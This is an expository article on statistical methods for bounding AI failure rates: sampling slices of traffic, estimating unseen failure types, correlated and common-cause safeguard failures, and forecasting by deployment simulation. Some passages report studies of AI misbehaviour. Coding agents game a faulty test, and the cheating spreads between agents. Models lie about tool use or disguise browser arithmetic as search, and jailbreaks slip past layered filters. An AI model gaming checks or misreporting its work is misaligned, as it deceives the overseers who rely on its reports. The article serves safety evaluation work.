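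A small direct sample of dangerous requests would lower the slice's bound far more. With 300 clean reviews, it would fall from 100 million to about 1 million. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) compares sampling only the items a search left out with sampling the whole population. In its example, the search left out 70% of the items, and 300 labels from those items gave the same bound as 431 from the whole population. The advantage of sampling directly grows as the left-out share shrinks. The dangerous slice is 0.01% of traffic, so sampling all traffic would take about 10,000 times as many reviews to get the same bound.

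The evaluator at least knows that this slice exists. If nobody had listed it, the evaluator would divide 468 million by 468 million and report 100% coverage.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models in its February 2026 risk report. The filters that block help with biological weapons did not run there for eleven months, during which about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of flagged traffic.

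Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and concluded that other such gaps were now more likely.

### Adding up the slices

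Suppose the evaluator can sample all four slices, allocates the 10,000 reviews in proportion to exposure, and finds no failures. The evaluator can turn this result into a figure for the whole system in at least three ways.

| Calculation (invented example) | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One 95% bound from the pooled reviews | 170,000 | How much harm could the four slices be doing together? |
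| Four separate 95% bounds, added | 680,000 | None, as a sum; each 170,000 is for someone interested in one slice alone |
| Four bounds that all hold together with 95% confidence, added | 1.0 million | What limit can people rely on for every slice at once? |

The sum of 680,000 is too high as a bound on the total because it assumes that the risk in every slice is as high as its bound allows. A slice with that much risk has a 5% chance of producing a clean sample, so four such slices would all do so only about once in 160,000 attempts. But the same bounds are too weak as a guarantee about every slice at once. Each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be nearly 20%.

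For a joint guarantee, the evaluator can divide the permitted 5% error equally among the four slices, giving each 1.25%. The 3.00 in the rule of three then becomes 4.38, and each slice's bound rises from 170,000 to about 249,000 units. For dangerous requests, the bound rises from 17 failures a month to 25. The shares can be unequal if the evaluator fixes them before seeing any results. Allowing 3.5% for the dangerous slice and 0.5% for each of the others would lower the bound on dangerous failures to 19 a month and raise the other three bounds to about 301,000 units.

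The joint guarantee is unnecessary when every review is clean. If the total is at most 170,000 units, no slice can exceed 170,000, so the pooled bound already limits all four. The joint guarantee becomes useful once reviews find failures. Three failures in general chat would raise the pooled bound to 440,000 units, which allows 44 failures on dangerous requests, but the dangerous slice's own bound would still be 249,000, or 25 failures.

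The pooled calculation is this simple only because the reviews are allocated in proportion to exposure. A formula that works for any allocation may give a very loose bound. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing AI benchmarks, gives such a formula for a weighted total across slices. Adapted to failures, it would give a bound of about 7 million units for the 10,000 clean, exposure-weighted reviews, roughly 40 times the pooled bound, because it allows for outcomes as variable as coin tosses.

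### Types of failure that nobody has seen

These bounds include every kind of failure the judge can recognise, but they don't separate familiar failures from new ones. A developer may have a fix or a contingency plan for a familiar failure, so it helps to know how often users will meet a new one.

The *Good–Turing estimator* is the usual tool. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they haven't seen. Suppose 10,000 interactions drawn at random from the invented system's traffic include 80 failures of 30 types, and 12 of those types appear exactly once. Dividing 12 by 10,000 suggests that about 0.12% of traffic is failures of types not yet seen.

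This works because any review could have come last, and it would then have revealed a new type of failure only if no other review contained that type. That is true of 12 reviews in 10,000, so the next review should have about the same chance of revealing a new type.

The 71% in the first table comes from a related formula, the Chao1 estimator, which *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses to estimate how many distinct items a model could produce. Chao1 also uses the number of types seen twice. If that is six, the estimated total is 30 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 42 types, and the evaluator knows 30 of them, or 71%. Chao1 tends to give a minimum for the total, so the true share could be much lower.

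#### Traffic and harm

In the invented system, 0.12% of traffic is 120,000 interactions a month. These would cause 120,000 units of harm if they were all in general chat, but 122 million if they included all 10,000 dangerous requests and 110,000 runs of coding agents. The Good–Turing estimate is the same in both cases. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the estimator to software releases and acknowledge that their version treats a crash on the sign-in screen and a cosmetic glitch alike. They leave weighting by severity to future work.

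An exposure-weighted sample partly solves this. Each failure in it represents 56,800 units of harm, so if 12 types were seen once each, the estimated harm from unseen types would be about 682,000 units. But severity is assigned by slice, and an unseen type could be much worse than the usual failure in its slice.

The estimate also depends on where the sample comes from. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimator to automated software testing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find bugs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the result then describes the generated inputs, which may be nothing like what users enter. An estimate from a red team's prompts would have the same problem.

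#### An estimate, not a bound

The Good–Turing figure is conservative only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, it was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples of 50, whereas a 95% upper bound should be in 95% of samples. If a sample contains no defects, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% after 10,000 reviews.

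*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the failure types are. With 10,000 reviews, it gives 95% confidence that the true share of traffic from unseen types is within about 5.1 percentage points of the estimate, so that share could be as high as 5.2%. When failures are rare, the total failure rate gives a simpler and tighter limit, because unseen types can't be more common than all failures put together. For 80 failures in 10,000 reviews, the upper bound is about 0.96%.

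The estimate also depends on how types are defined. If six of the 12 types seen once were really the same defect in different words, merging them would halve the estimate to 0.06%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* notes that grouping items by wording inflates the estimate. Repeated use by one person can lower it. If someone meets the same odd failure in five sessions, it no longer counts as a type seen once, even if nobody else in the sample has met it. Counting the users who met each failure, instead of the sessions, would be more cautious.

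Fixing one failure can also expose new ones. Suppose a coding agent crashes early in 2% of its runs. Nobody can observe what it would have done next in those runs, and fixing the crash could reveal new failures in up to 2% of runs, or almost 20,000 runs a month in the invented system. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe their estimate as a snapshot of the current version, so the evaluator would need a new sample after the fix.

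#### Testing until new types become rare

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a true upper bound that a developer can check after every session. It again uses an imaginary gambler, who bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some limit. With a limit of 10% and the largest bet allowed, each session without a new type multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and each new type divides it by ten. New types are common early in testing, and a gambler who started then would lose nearly everything, so the method splits the stake among gamblers who start at different times. The calculation works because the chance of a new type can only fall as the list of known types grows.

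The method was tested on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions. An AI judge described the failures, and software grouped the descriptions into 538 types. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of further sessions would contain a new type of failure. Its bounds were tighter than those from a standard Good–Turing calculation, which is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance.

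That is a modest assurance for so many sessions, because only about a fifth of them could be counted as failures. An earlier AI judge had given the rest high scores, and the researchers counted those as free of failures without checking them again. The test therefore could not detect any type of failure that occurred only in those sessions.

Using an AI judge in place of some trusted labels requires running more sessions. One version reduced the average number of trusted labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but it had to run 8,943 sessions. It would save money only if a trusted label cost more than about 2.7 times as much as running a session. The method also allows a sample that over-represents some tasks, provided the developer knows by how much. In principle, an evaluator could use this to bound unseen types' share of exposure instead of their share of traffic.

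### Blind-spot mass

A slice with one review is hardly better known than a slice with none. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure that takes this into account. They divide the situations a system can meet into states and add up the probability of every state with fewer than $\tau$ examples in the sample:

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}$$

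Here $P(x)$ is how often state $x$ occurs in use, $N_n(x)$ is the number of times it appears among $n$ examples, and the last term is 1 if $N_n(x)$ is below $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 1$, the expression gives the share of traffic in states that never appear in the examples, which Good–Turing estimates. A second version multiplies each state's term by a risk weight.

The weighted version is useful for the invented system. If the evaluator samples by volume and requires at least 100 reviews per slice, coding agents (99 reviews) and dangerous requests (one review) both fall short. These two slices make up 1% of traffic but 52% of exposure weight. This is a good reason to require a minimum number of reviews before counting a slice as covered.

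The researchers tested their measure on wearable motion sensors and hospital records, not on language models. The main sensor dataset had 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities, such as walking, climbing stairs and falling. The hospital data had 275 admissions, sorted by diagnosis code. With $\tau = 5$, blind-spot mass was about 95% in both, and they take the match as evidence of a general problem in machine learning.

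The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided the states. If the 12 activities were the only states, at most 11 could have fewer than five recordings, and blind-spot mass would be under 3%. It reached 95% after they split the activities by sensor angle and movement intensity. In the hospital data, 95% means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times, which is unsurprising in such a small sample.

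For these results, Pal and colleagues took each state's share of the sample as its probability instead of using the Good–Turing formula, despite the paper's subtitle. This gives every unseen state a probability of zero. Their figures therefore measure how thinly the data covers the states it contains, but can't measure how much lies outside it. The system also doesn't necessarily fail in thinly covered states.

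### A model coverage report

Williams and colleagues divide coverage into a sample-size problem and an auditing problem, because a large enough sample doesn't help if the judge can't recognise the misbehaviour in it. A coverage report should therefore give both the number of reviews and the judge's accuracy.

The table at the end of this section is a model report for the invented system when nobody can judge the dangerous requests and the other 10,000 reviews are clean. Judge accuracy is the share of planted failures that the judge caught, and the bounds allow for the ones it misses. For coding agents, an accuracy of 60% raises the bound from 140,000 to 234,000 units. The pooled bound is also 234,000, because all the remaining harm could be in that slice. (The calculation treats the accuracy figures as exact, which flatters the result.)

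The exclusions column gives the share of each slice that is missing from the sampling frame. The bounds assume that the missing interactions fail as often as the rest. Without that assumption, the missing tenth of health conversations could add as much as 18 million units, more than 100 times the bound for the whole slice. Counting all the missing interactions as unsampled would lower coverage from 82.4% to 71.5%.

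*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has a stricter rule for missing evidence. If assessors lack adequate access at any stage of a system's life, the overall rating is "inadequate access". A developer therefore can't use good results at other stages to offset the gap, but a reader who sees only the overall rating learns nothing about what assessors did examine. Listing the unsampled exposure separately keeps the evidence from the three sampled slices and still makes the gap clear.

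| Slice (invented example) | Share of exposure | Reviews | Failures | Harm could be up to | Judge accuracy | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 15.8% | 1,923 | 0 | 148,000 | 95% | 5%: users who opted out |
| Health and emotional advice | 31.7% | 3,846 | 0 | 156,000 | 90% | 10%: users who opted out |
| Coding agents with tool access | 34.9% | 4,231 | 0 | 234,000 | 60% | 20%: customers whose logs the developer doesn't keep |
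| All sampled slices, pooled | 82.4% | 10,000 | 0 | 234,000 | As above | As above |
| **Not sampled:** requests touching dangerous biology or cyberattack | 17.6% | 0 | Unknown | 100 million | Not tested | 100%: no qualified judges |
| **Not sampled:** uses missing from the list of slices | Unknown | 0 | Unknown | No limit known | Not tested | Unknown |

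## What changes when failures in different slices are linked?

Every bound so far is calculated as if each review were independent evidence. This overstates the evidence when the reviews come from only a few accounts, because one person's requests tend to succeed or fail together. A common cause can also produce failures in several slices at once, which makes a very bad month more likely even if the average harm stays the same.

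### Twenty reviews from one account

Suppose the evaluator of the invented system has to request access to dangerous conversations account by account, and reviews 20 requests from each of 88 accounts, or 1,760 in all. A user with a working jailbreak will probably keep using it, so a few accounts may contain most of the failures. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the *intra-cluster correlation*, $\rho$. It is 0 if two reviews from the same account are no more alike than two from different accounts, and 1 if every account either always fails or never does. With $m$ reviews per account, the *design effect* is

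$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent reviews that would give the same precision. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the 1,760 reviews give the same precision as about 168 independent ones. If all 1,760 are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.8% for the slice instead of 0.17%. There could then be as many as about 180 failures a month on dangerous requests, instead of 17.

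Reading more reviews from the same accounts would barely help, since forty from each would raise the effective sample size only from 168 to 172. Spreading the current number of reviews across 880 accounts, with two from each, would raise it to 1,173.

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial bound is only a rough shortcut, because the design effect describes an estimate's variance, not the chance of a clean sample. Kaur prefers a *beta-binomial* model, which draws each account's failure rate from a beta distribution. In the invented case, this model's bound is roughly half the shortcut's.

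| Assumption about 1,760 clean reviews from 88 accounts (invented example) | Upper bound | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews are independent | 0.17% | 17 |
| $\rho$ = 0.5, beta-binomial model | 0.94% | 94 |
| $\rho$ = 0.5, effective sample size | 1.8% | 180 |
| $\rho$ could be anything | 3.3% | 335 |

The last row treats each account as a single observation. The chance that all twenty of an account's reviews are clean is no higher than the chance that any one of them is, so 88 clean accounts support an upper bound of about 3 in 88 on the failure rate, however correlated the reviews within an account are.

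These wider bounds are necessary because the evaluator sampled accounts. If the evaluator had drawn individual requests at random from the complete log, the 0.17% bound would hold for that month even if all the requests within each account were alike. But a claim about next month, when other people will be sending the requests, would still depend on the number of accounts in the sample.

#### Where the correlation comes from

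A clean sample can't show which row applies. Every review has the same result, both within and across accounts, and a correlation can't be calculated from results that never vary. The standard formula has the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which start from the ordinary variance and add a term for each pair of results in the same cluster, found by multiplying their distances from the average. In a clean sample, all those distances are zero, so the clustered standard error is zero.

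The evaluator therefore has to estimate $\rho$ from other data, such as earlier months in which failures did occur or milder lapses that are common enough to measure. Neither source is ideal. For example, mild lapses may be scattered across accounts while successful jailbreaks are concentrated in a few.

Published correlations vary too much to suggest a safe default. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with an average correlation of 0.896 among questions that share a rule. Correcting for this widened the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. For the invented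 accounts, the shortcut would give a bound of about 1.0% with the first correlation and 3.1% with the second.

Repeated answers to the same question can be more correlated on one task than on another, even when models score equally well on both. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's 2026 guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One task was to answer word problems about simple tables, and the other was to judge whether arguments were valid. Repeated answers to the same question agreed more closely on the table task, and the table questions differed more from one another. Repeating a table question therefore adds less information than repeating an argument question.

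Tools for handling clusters are now easy to get. Miller, who works at Anthropic, found that clustered standard errors on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, were about three times the ordinary ones, and advises publishing the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. *Scoring Metrics*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect, describes an interval for yes-or-no scores that uses an effective sample size when the evaluator specifies the clusters. Changing the sample size may not be enough, however. Anglin's *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found, in simulations of texts grouped by person, that accurate intervals also needed an adjustment to the degrees of freedom to account for how few people the texts came from. This matters for judges too, because an evaluator might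 measure a judge's sensitivity on many failures from a few users.

Kaur wants developers to publish $\rho$ or an upper limit for it, and cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 as an example of the problem with leaving it out. The model gave at least one response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but didn't report in the card how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so outsiders can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate that users experience.

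### The average and the worst month

Links between failures in different slices do not change expected total risk. Expected total harm is the sum of the expected harms in each slice, so the invented system's figure of 2.17 million units a month would be the same whether its slices failed together or separately. The pooled bound of 170,000 units after 10,000 clean reviews also remains valid for the month it covers, because the evaluator drew the reviews at random from interactions that had already taken place.

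Links between failures change the chance of an extreme outcome. Suppose a system has ten slices, each with a 1% chance of developing a serious defect during the year.

| How the defects are linked (invented example) | Average number of defective slices | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two at once | 0.1 | 10% | 0 |
| Independent | 0.1 | 9.6% | About 2 in 100 million |
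| Two groups of five, each with its own shared defect | 0.1 | About 2% | About 2% |
| One defect shared by all ten | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |

When all ten slices are fully linked, so that one cause disables them all, five or more defective slices are about 400,000 times as likely as when slices fail independently. Two separate causes that each disable five slices are worse, making that outcome about twice as likely as full linkage does.

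The third column illustrates the *Fréchet bounds*, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If slice $i$ has probability $p_i$ of a defect, then

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one defect}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

The limits here are 1% and 10%. They hold for every possible pattern of links, so an evaluator who knows only the individual probabilities can't narrow the range. A developer who wants to avoid any defect is better off with strongly linked slices, which leave a 99% chance of a year without one. Someone planning for a disaster, such as an insurer or a regulator, would prefer the defects to come one at a time.

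### Safeguards that fail together

Assuming that layered safeguards fail independently is optimistic. Suppose the invented model complies with 1% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter would miss 1% of the dangerous answers if the model complied with every request. If these failures are independent, 0.01% of dangerous requests get through, or one of the month's 10,000. But the Fréchet bounds for joint failure allow any share from zero to 1%. If the filter misses exactly the dangerous answers the model gives, 100 requests a month get through, the same number as with no filter.

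Both layers probably miss some of the same attacks. An attacker who disguises a request in code or an obscure language may confuse both, and developers may have trained both on the same examples of misuse. AI judges also share blind spots.

Nuclear engineers have long had to allow for events that disable a pump and its backup together. Their simplest tool is the *beta-factor model*, in which a share $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from a common cause. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from a maker of reliability software, the model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. If each layer fails with probability $Q$, the chance that two layers fail together is approximately

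$$\beta Q + \big((1-\beta)\,Q\big)^2$$

With $Q$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 10%, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.108%. Eleven dangerous requests a month would get through instead of one. A third layer of the same quality would lower the figure only to ten, because a common cause would still defeat all three layers. If the three layers were independent, one request would get through about every eight years.

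The model is crude, since a real event may disable only two layers out of three. A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists it beside the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models, which allow for such partial failures but need more parameters. Nuclear engineers can estimate those parameters from decades of equipment failure records. AI developers probably have too few comparable records to do this, so a $\beta$ of 10% for an AI model and its filter would be little more than a guess.

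Evaluators can measure the overlap by testing the filter on requests that the model failed on. If they collect 100 of these at random and the filter stops them all, the upper bound on its miss rate for such requests is about 3%. Multiplying this by the model's 1% failure rate gives a joint failure rate of at most 0.03%, or three requests a month. This calculation does not assume that the model and filter fail independently, but it does treat the model's 1% as known.

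### What slices have in common

The most obvious link between slices is that the same weights handle all of them. Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers to general questions from zero to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score on a separate test from 56.3% to 46.2%. A developer who tested only the model's financial advice would have missed both changes.

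The researchers then shifted the damaged model's internal activity in a direction they had associated with honesty in the original model. This raised the honesty score above its original level and reduced the misaligned rate to between 20% and 25%, depending on the method. Since one adjustment improved both, the dishonesty and the misalignment probably shared part of their cause, though about half of the misalignment remained.

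Slices linked through the model's weights can still fail to different degrees. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. It also reports that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this works for other kinds of training, developers might be able to forecast which slices an update will damage. One bad training run could ruin health advice and leave coding agents almost unharmed, which is a reason not to apply the beta-factor model too literally.

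Filters and settings link slices too. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one setting removed both the bioweapon filters and the evidence that they were missing. Updates also link slices. When a developer replaces a model or a system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message) for all users at once, every slice changes at the same time. Clean samples from the previous month then become weaker evidence for every slice, so the evaluator can't rely on the slices tested most recently.

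### Agents that copy one another

Agents that read each other's work can pass on a failure even if no defect in the model would have caused it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. *Reward hacking* means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions banned workarounds and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

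When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of teammates' submissions. In the first round, 33% cheated, when the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted it. The sentence didn't invite agents to cheat, and a developer could easily put a similar one in a system prompt that reaches thousands of agents.

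Copying had a larger effect once cheats appeared in the record. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. So a judge that catches almost every failure can't stop failures from spreading if other agents can still read the rejected work.

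Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. Warnings were much less effective when the record marked a cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

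Cheating did not always spread. On the second problem in the network experiment, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same condition (70%, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was much smaller (39% compared with 32%). One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

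Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem that honest code could not pass. The results are strong evidence that copying can link coding agents' failures in such situations, but they don't show how often a first cheat arises in real deployments or whether cheating can spread from coding to other areas, such as health advice.

For an evaluator, a team of agents is a cluster, and sampling whole clusters of this size greatly reduces the effective sample size. Suppose a sample contains every run from ten teams of 256 agents. Even if the correlation between runs in the same team is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 255 × 0.05 = 13.75, so the 2,560 runs provide about as much information as 186 independent runs. Sampling a few runs from each of many teams would be far more informative. Agents, like other components, can be safe alone but unsafe in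 combination, so the evaluator also has to observe them in their teams. Testing them individually would miss most of the cheating.

### When a link helps

A defect shared across slices can be detected in a slice that is easy to sample. Suppose again that nobody can judge the invented system's dangerous requests, and that all 10,000 reviews of the other three slices are clean. A defect that caused 0.1% of interactions in every slice to fail would have produced about ten failures among those reviews, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. The clean sample is therefore good evidence against such a defect, including in the slice that nobody examined.

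The evaluator can turn this into a bound by assuming a limit on how much worse the unsampled slice could be. The upper bound on the exposure-weighted failure rate in the three sampled slices is 0.03%.

| Assumption about dangerous requests (invented example) | Upper bound on failures a month | Harm could be up to |
|---|---|---|
| They fail no more often than the sampled slices | 3 | 30,000 |
| They fail at most 10 times as often | 30 | 300,000 |
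| They fail at most 100 times as often | 300 | 3 million |
| No assumption | 10,000 | 100 million |

Even the weak assumption in the third row reduces the possible harm by a factor of more than 30. But no number of reviews from the other slices can support that assumption, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as tests that compare the slices in earlier versions of the model.

The assumption is hard to defend for dangerous requests. Some users work hard to get past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons, while few try to trick it into giving a bad film recommendation. A new jailbreak could raise the failure rate on dangerous requests a thousandfold and leave every other slice unchanged. The assumption is more plausible for defects that don't depend on the topic, such as a tendency to invent facts or claim that unfinished work is done.

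### Pooling slices in one model

*Hierarchical models* estimate how similar the slices are instead of fixing a limit in advance. They treat each slice's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution and use all the reviews to estimate both the distribution and the individual rates. This *partial pooling* keeps the estimate for a slice with many reviews close to its own results and pulls the estimate for a slice with few reviews towards the group average.

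*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers software for fitting such models to AI evaluations, including ones with fewer than 20 results per test. In its example, a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. The paper also argues that analysing every domain separately leads to overconfident claims about differences between AI models. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends a hierarchical beta-binomial model because it reduces the noise from tasks with few questions. In NIST's comparison of 22 language models, a related method gave narrower intervals than simple averages. NIST notes that the method relies on more assumptions, only some of which can be checked against the data.

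One of those assumptions is that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect any particular slice to differ from the others. When a slice differs, pooling can hide it. Suppose a hierarchical model uses results from the other slices of the invented system to predict failure rates of about 0.1%, with as much confidence as 2,000 reviews would give. (In the beta-binomial version, this prediction is a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1,998.) The evaluator then reviews 50 dangerous requests.

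| Result of 50 reviews (invented example) | Estimate from the slice alone | Upper bound from the slice alone | Pooled estimate | Pooled upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0% | 5.8% | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| Two failures | 4% | 12.1% | 0.20% | 0.38% |

When the evaluator finds two failures in 50 reviews, the pooled estimate is only a twentieth of the observed rate. A careful analyst would at least notice a problem, because under the pooling model the chance of two or more failures is only about 1 in 600. A result with no failures is more misleading, because nothing in the data looks odd. Pooling reduces the upper bound on the failure rate from 5.8% to 0.23%, yet a slice with a true failure rate of 2% would produce 50 clean reviews 36% of the time. Nearly all of the apparent precision comes from assuming that dangerous requests resemble film recommendations and coding tasks.

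The model estimates how much slices vary, but data from three other slices can provide very little information about how unusual a fourth might be. The choice of prior for that variation can then largely determine the answer, as the choice of prior does for a single slice without failures.

Pooling is easier to justify among many similar slices, such as 50 everyday topics within general chat, where one unusual topic would do limited harm. For dangerous requests, the evaluator should publish the bound from that slice's reviews alone next to any pooled figure. If the two differ as much as 5.8% and 0.23%, the deployment decision should rest on the larger one unless there is separate evidence that the slices are alike.

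## Do samples taken before release predict behaviour after it?

A developer deciding whether to release a new model has no user traffic from it to sample. One alternative is to collect what users asked the previous model and see how the new one answers, which OpenAI calls *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues tested it on the GPT-5 series and published their results in June 2026.

### Replaying old conversations

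The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from the old model's recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use AI to search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the judge's instructions for each, and record the share of replies that the judge flags. That share is the forecast.
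5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included lying about tools and claiming that unfinished work was done. The forecasts apply only to the filtered traffic described earlier, which excludes coding agents and business use, among other things.

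The researchers forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 using traffic from each model's predecessor. They made the first two forecasts in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on 6 March, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. This is a fair test of accuracy, but OpenAI did not have the revised numbers when it decided to release the model.

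### How good were the forecasts?

Simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes in disallowed content in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and OpenAI's Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Simulation looks better, but with so few cases the gap between the percentages overstates the evidence. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt and the tests therefore predicted no change. In the other ten cases, simulation was right nine times and the Challenging Prompts seven. When smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

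Simulation also forecasts the rates themselves, with mixed results for GPT-5.4.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

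The forecast in the first row was impressive, because it was within 5% even though the rate tripled. The worst forecast was in the last row, for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses the web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate was forecast to fall sharply, but it more than tripled and ended up 21 times the forecast.

Across all three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

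The researchers had registered a prediction that simulation would beat this assumption of no change, and it didn't. Its forecast was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score, which measures how surprising the actual counts would be if the forecast were true, was slightly worse. Without the fabricated facts category, simulation would have had the better average. That category may be unreliable, because OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms there. But registering a prediction is meant to stop researchers from dropping a category after seeing the result.

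Simulation beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where they changed less. Large changes matter most for a release decision. However, the first group was chosen because its rates changed that much, so a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong there by a factor of at least 1.5. Nobody knows before release which categories will belong to that group.

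The evidence that simulation predicts better than the adversarial prompts also weakened. To turn the adversarial-prompt results into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category through only three earlier models. They later corrected a mistake in these forecasts, which reduced simulation's lead from eight of nine categories to six. The result is still narrowly statistically significant, but the researchers no longer treat it as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

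#### New kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release. However, this is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers ran the search when they already knew about it.

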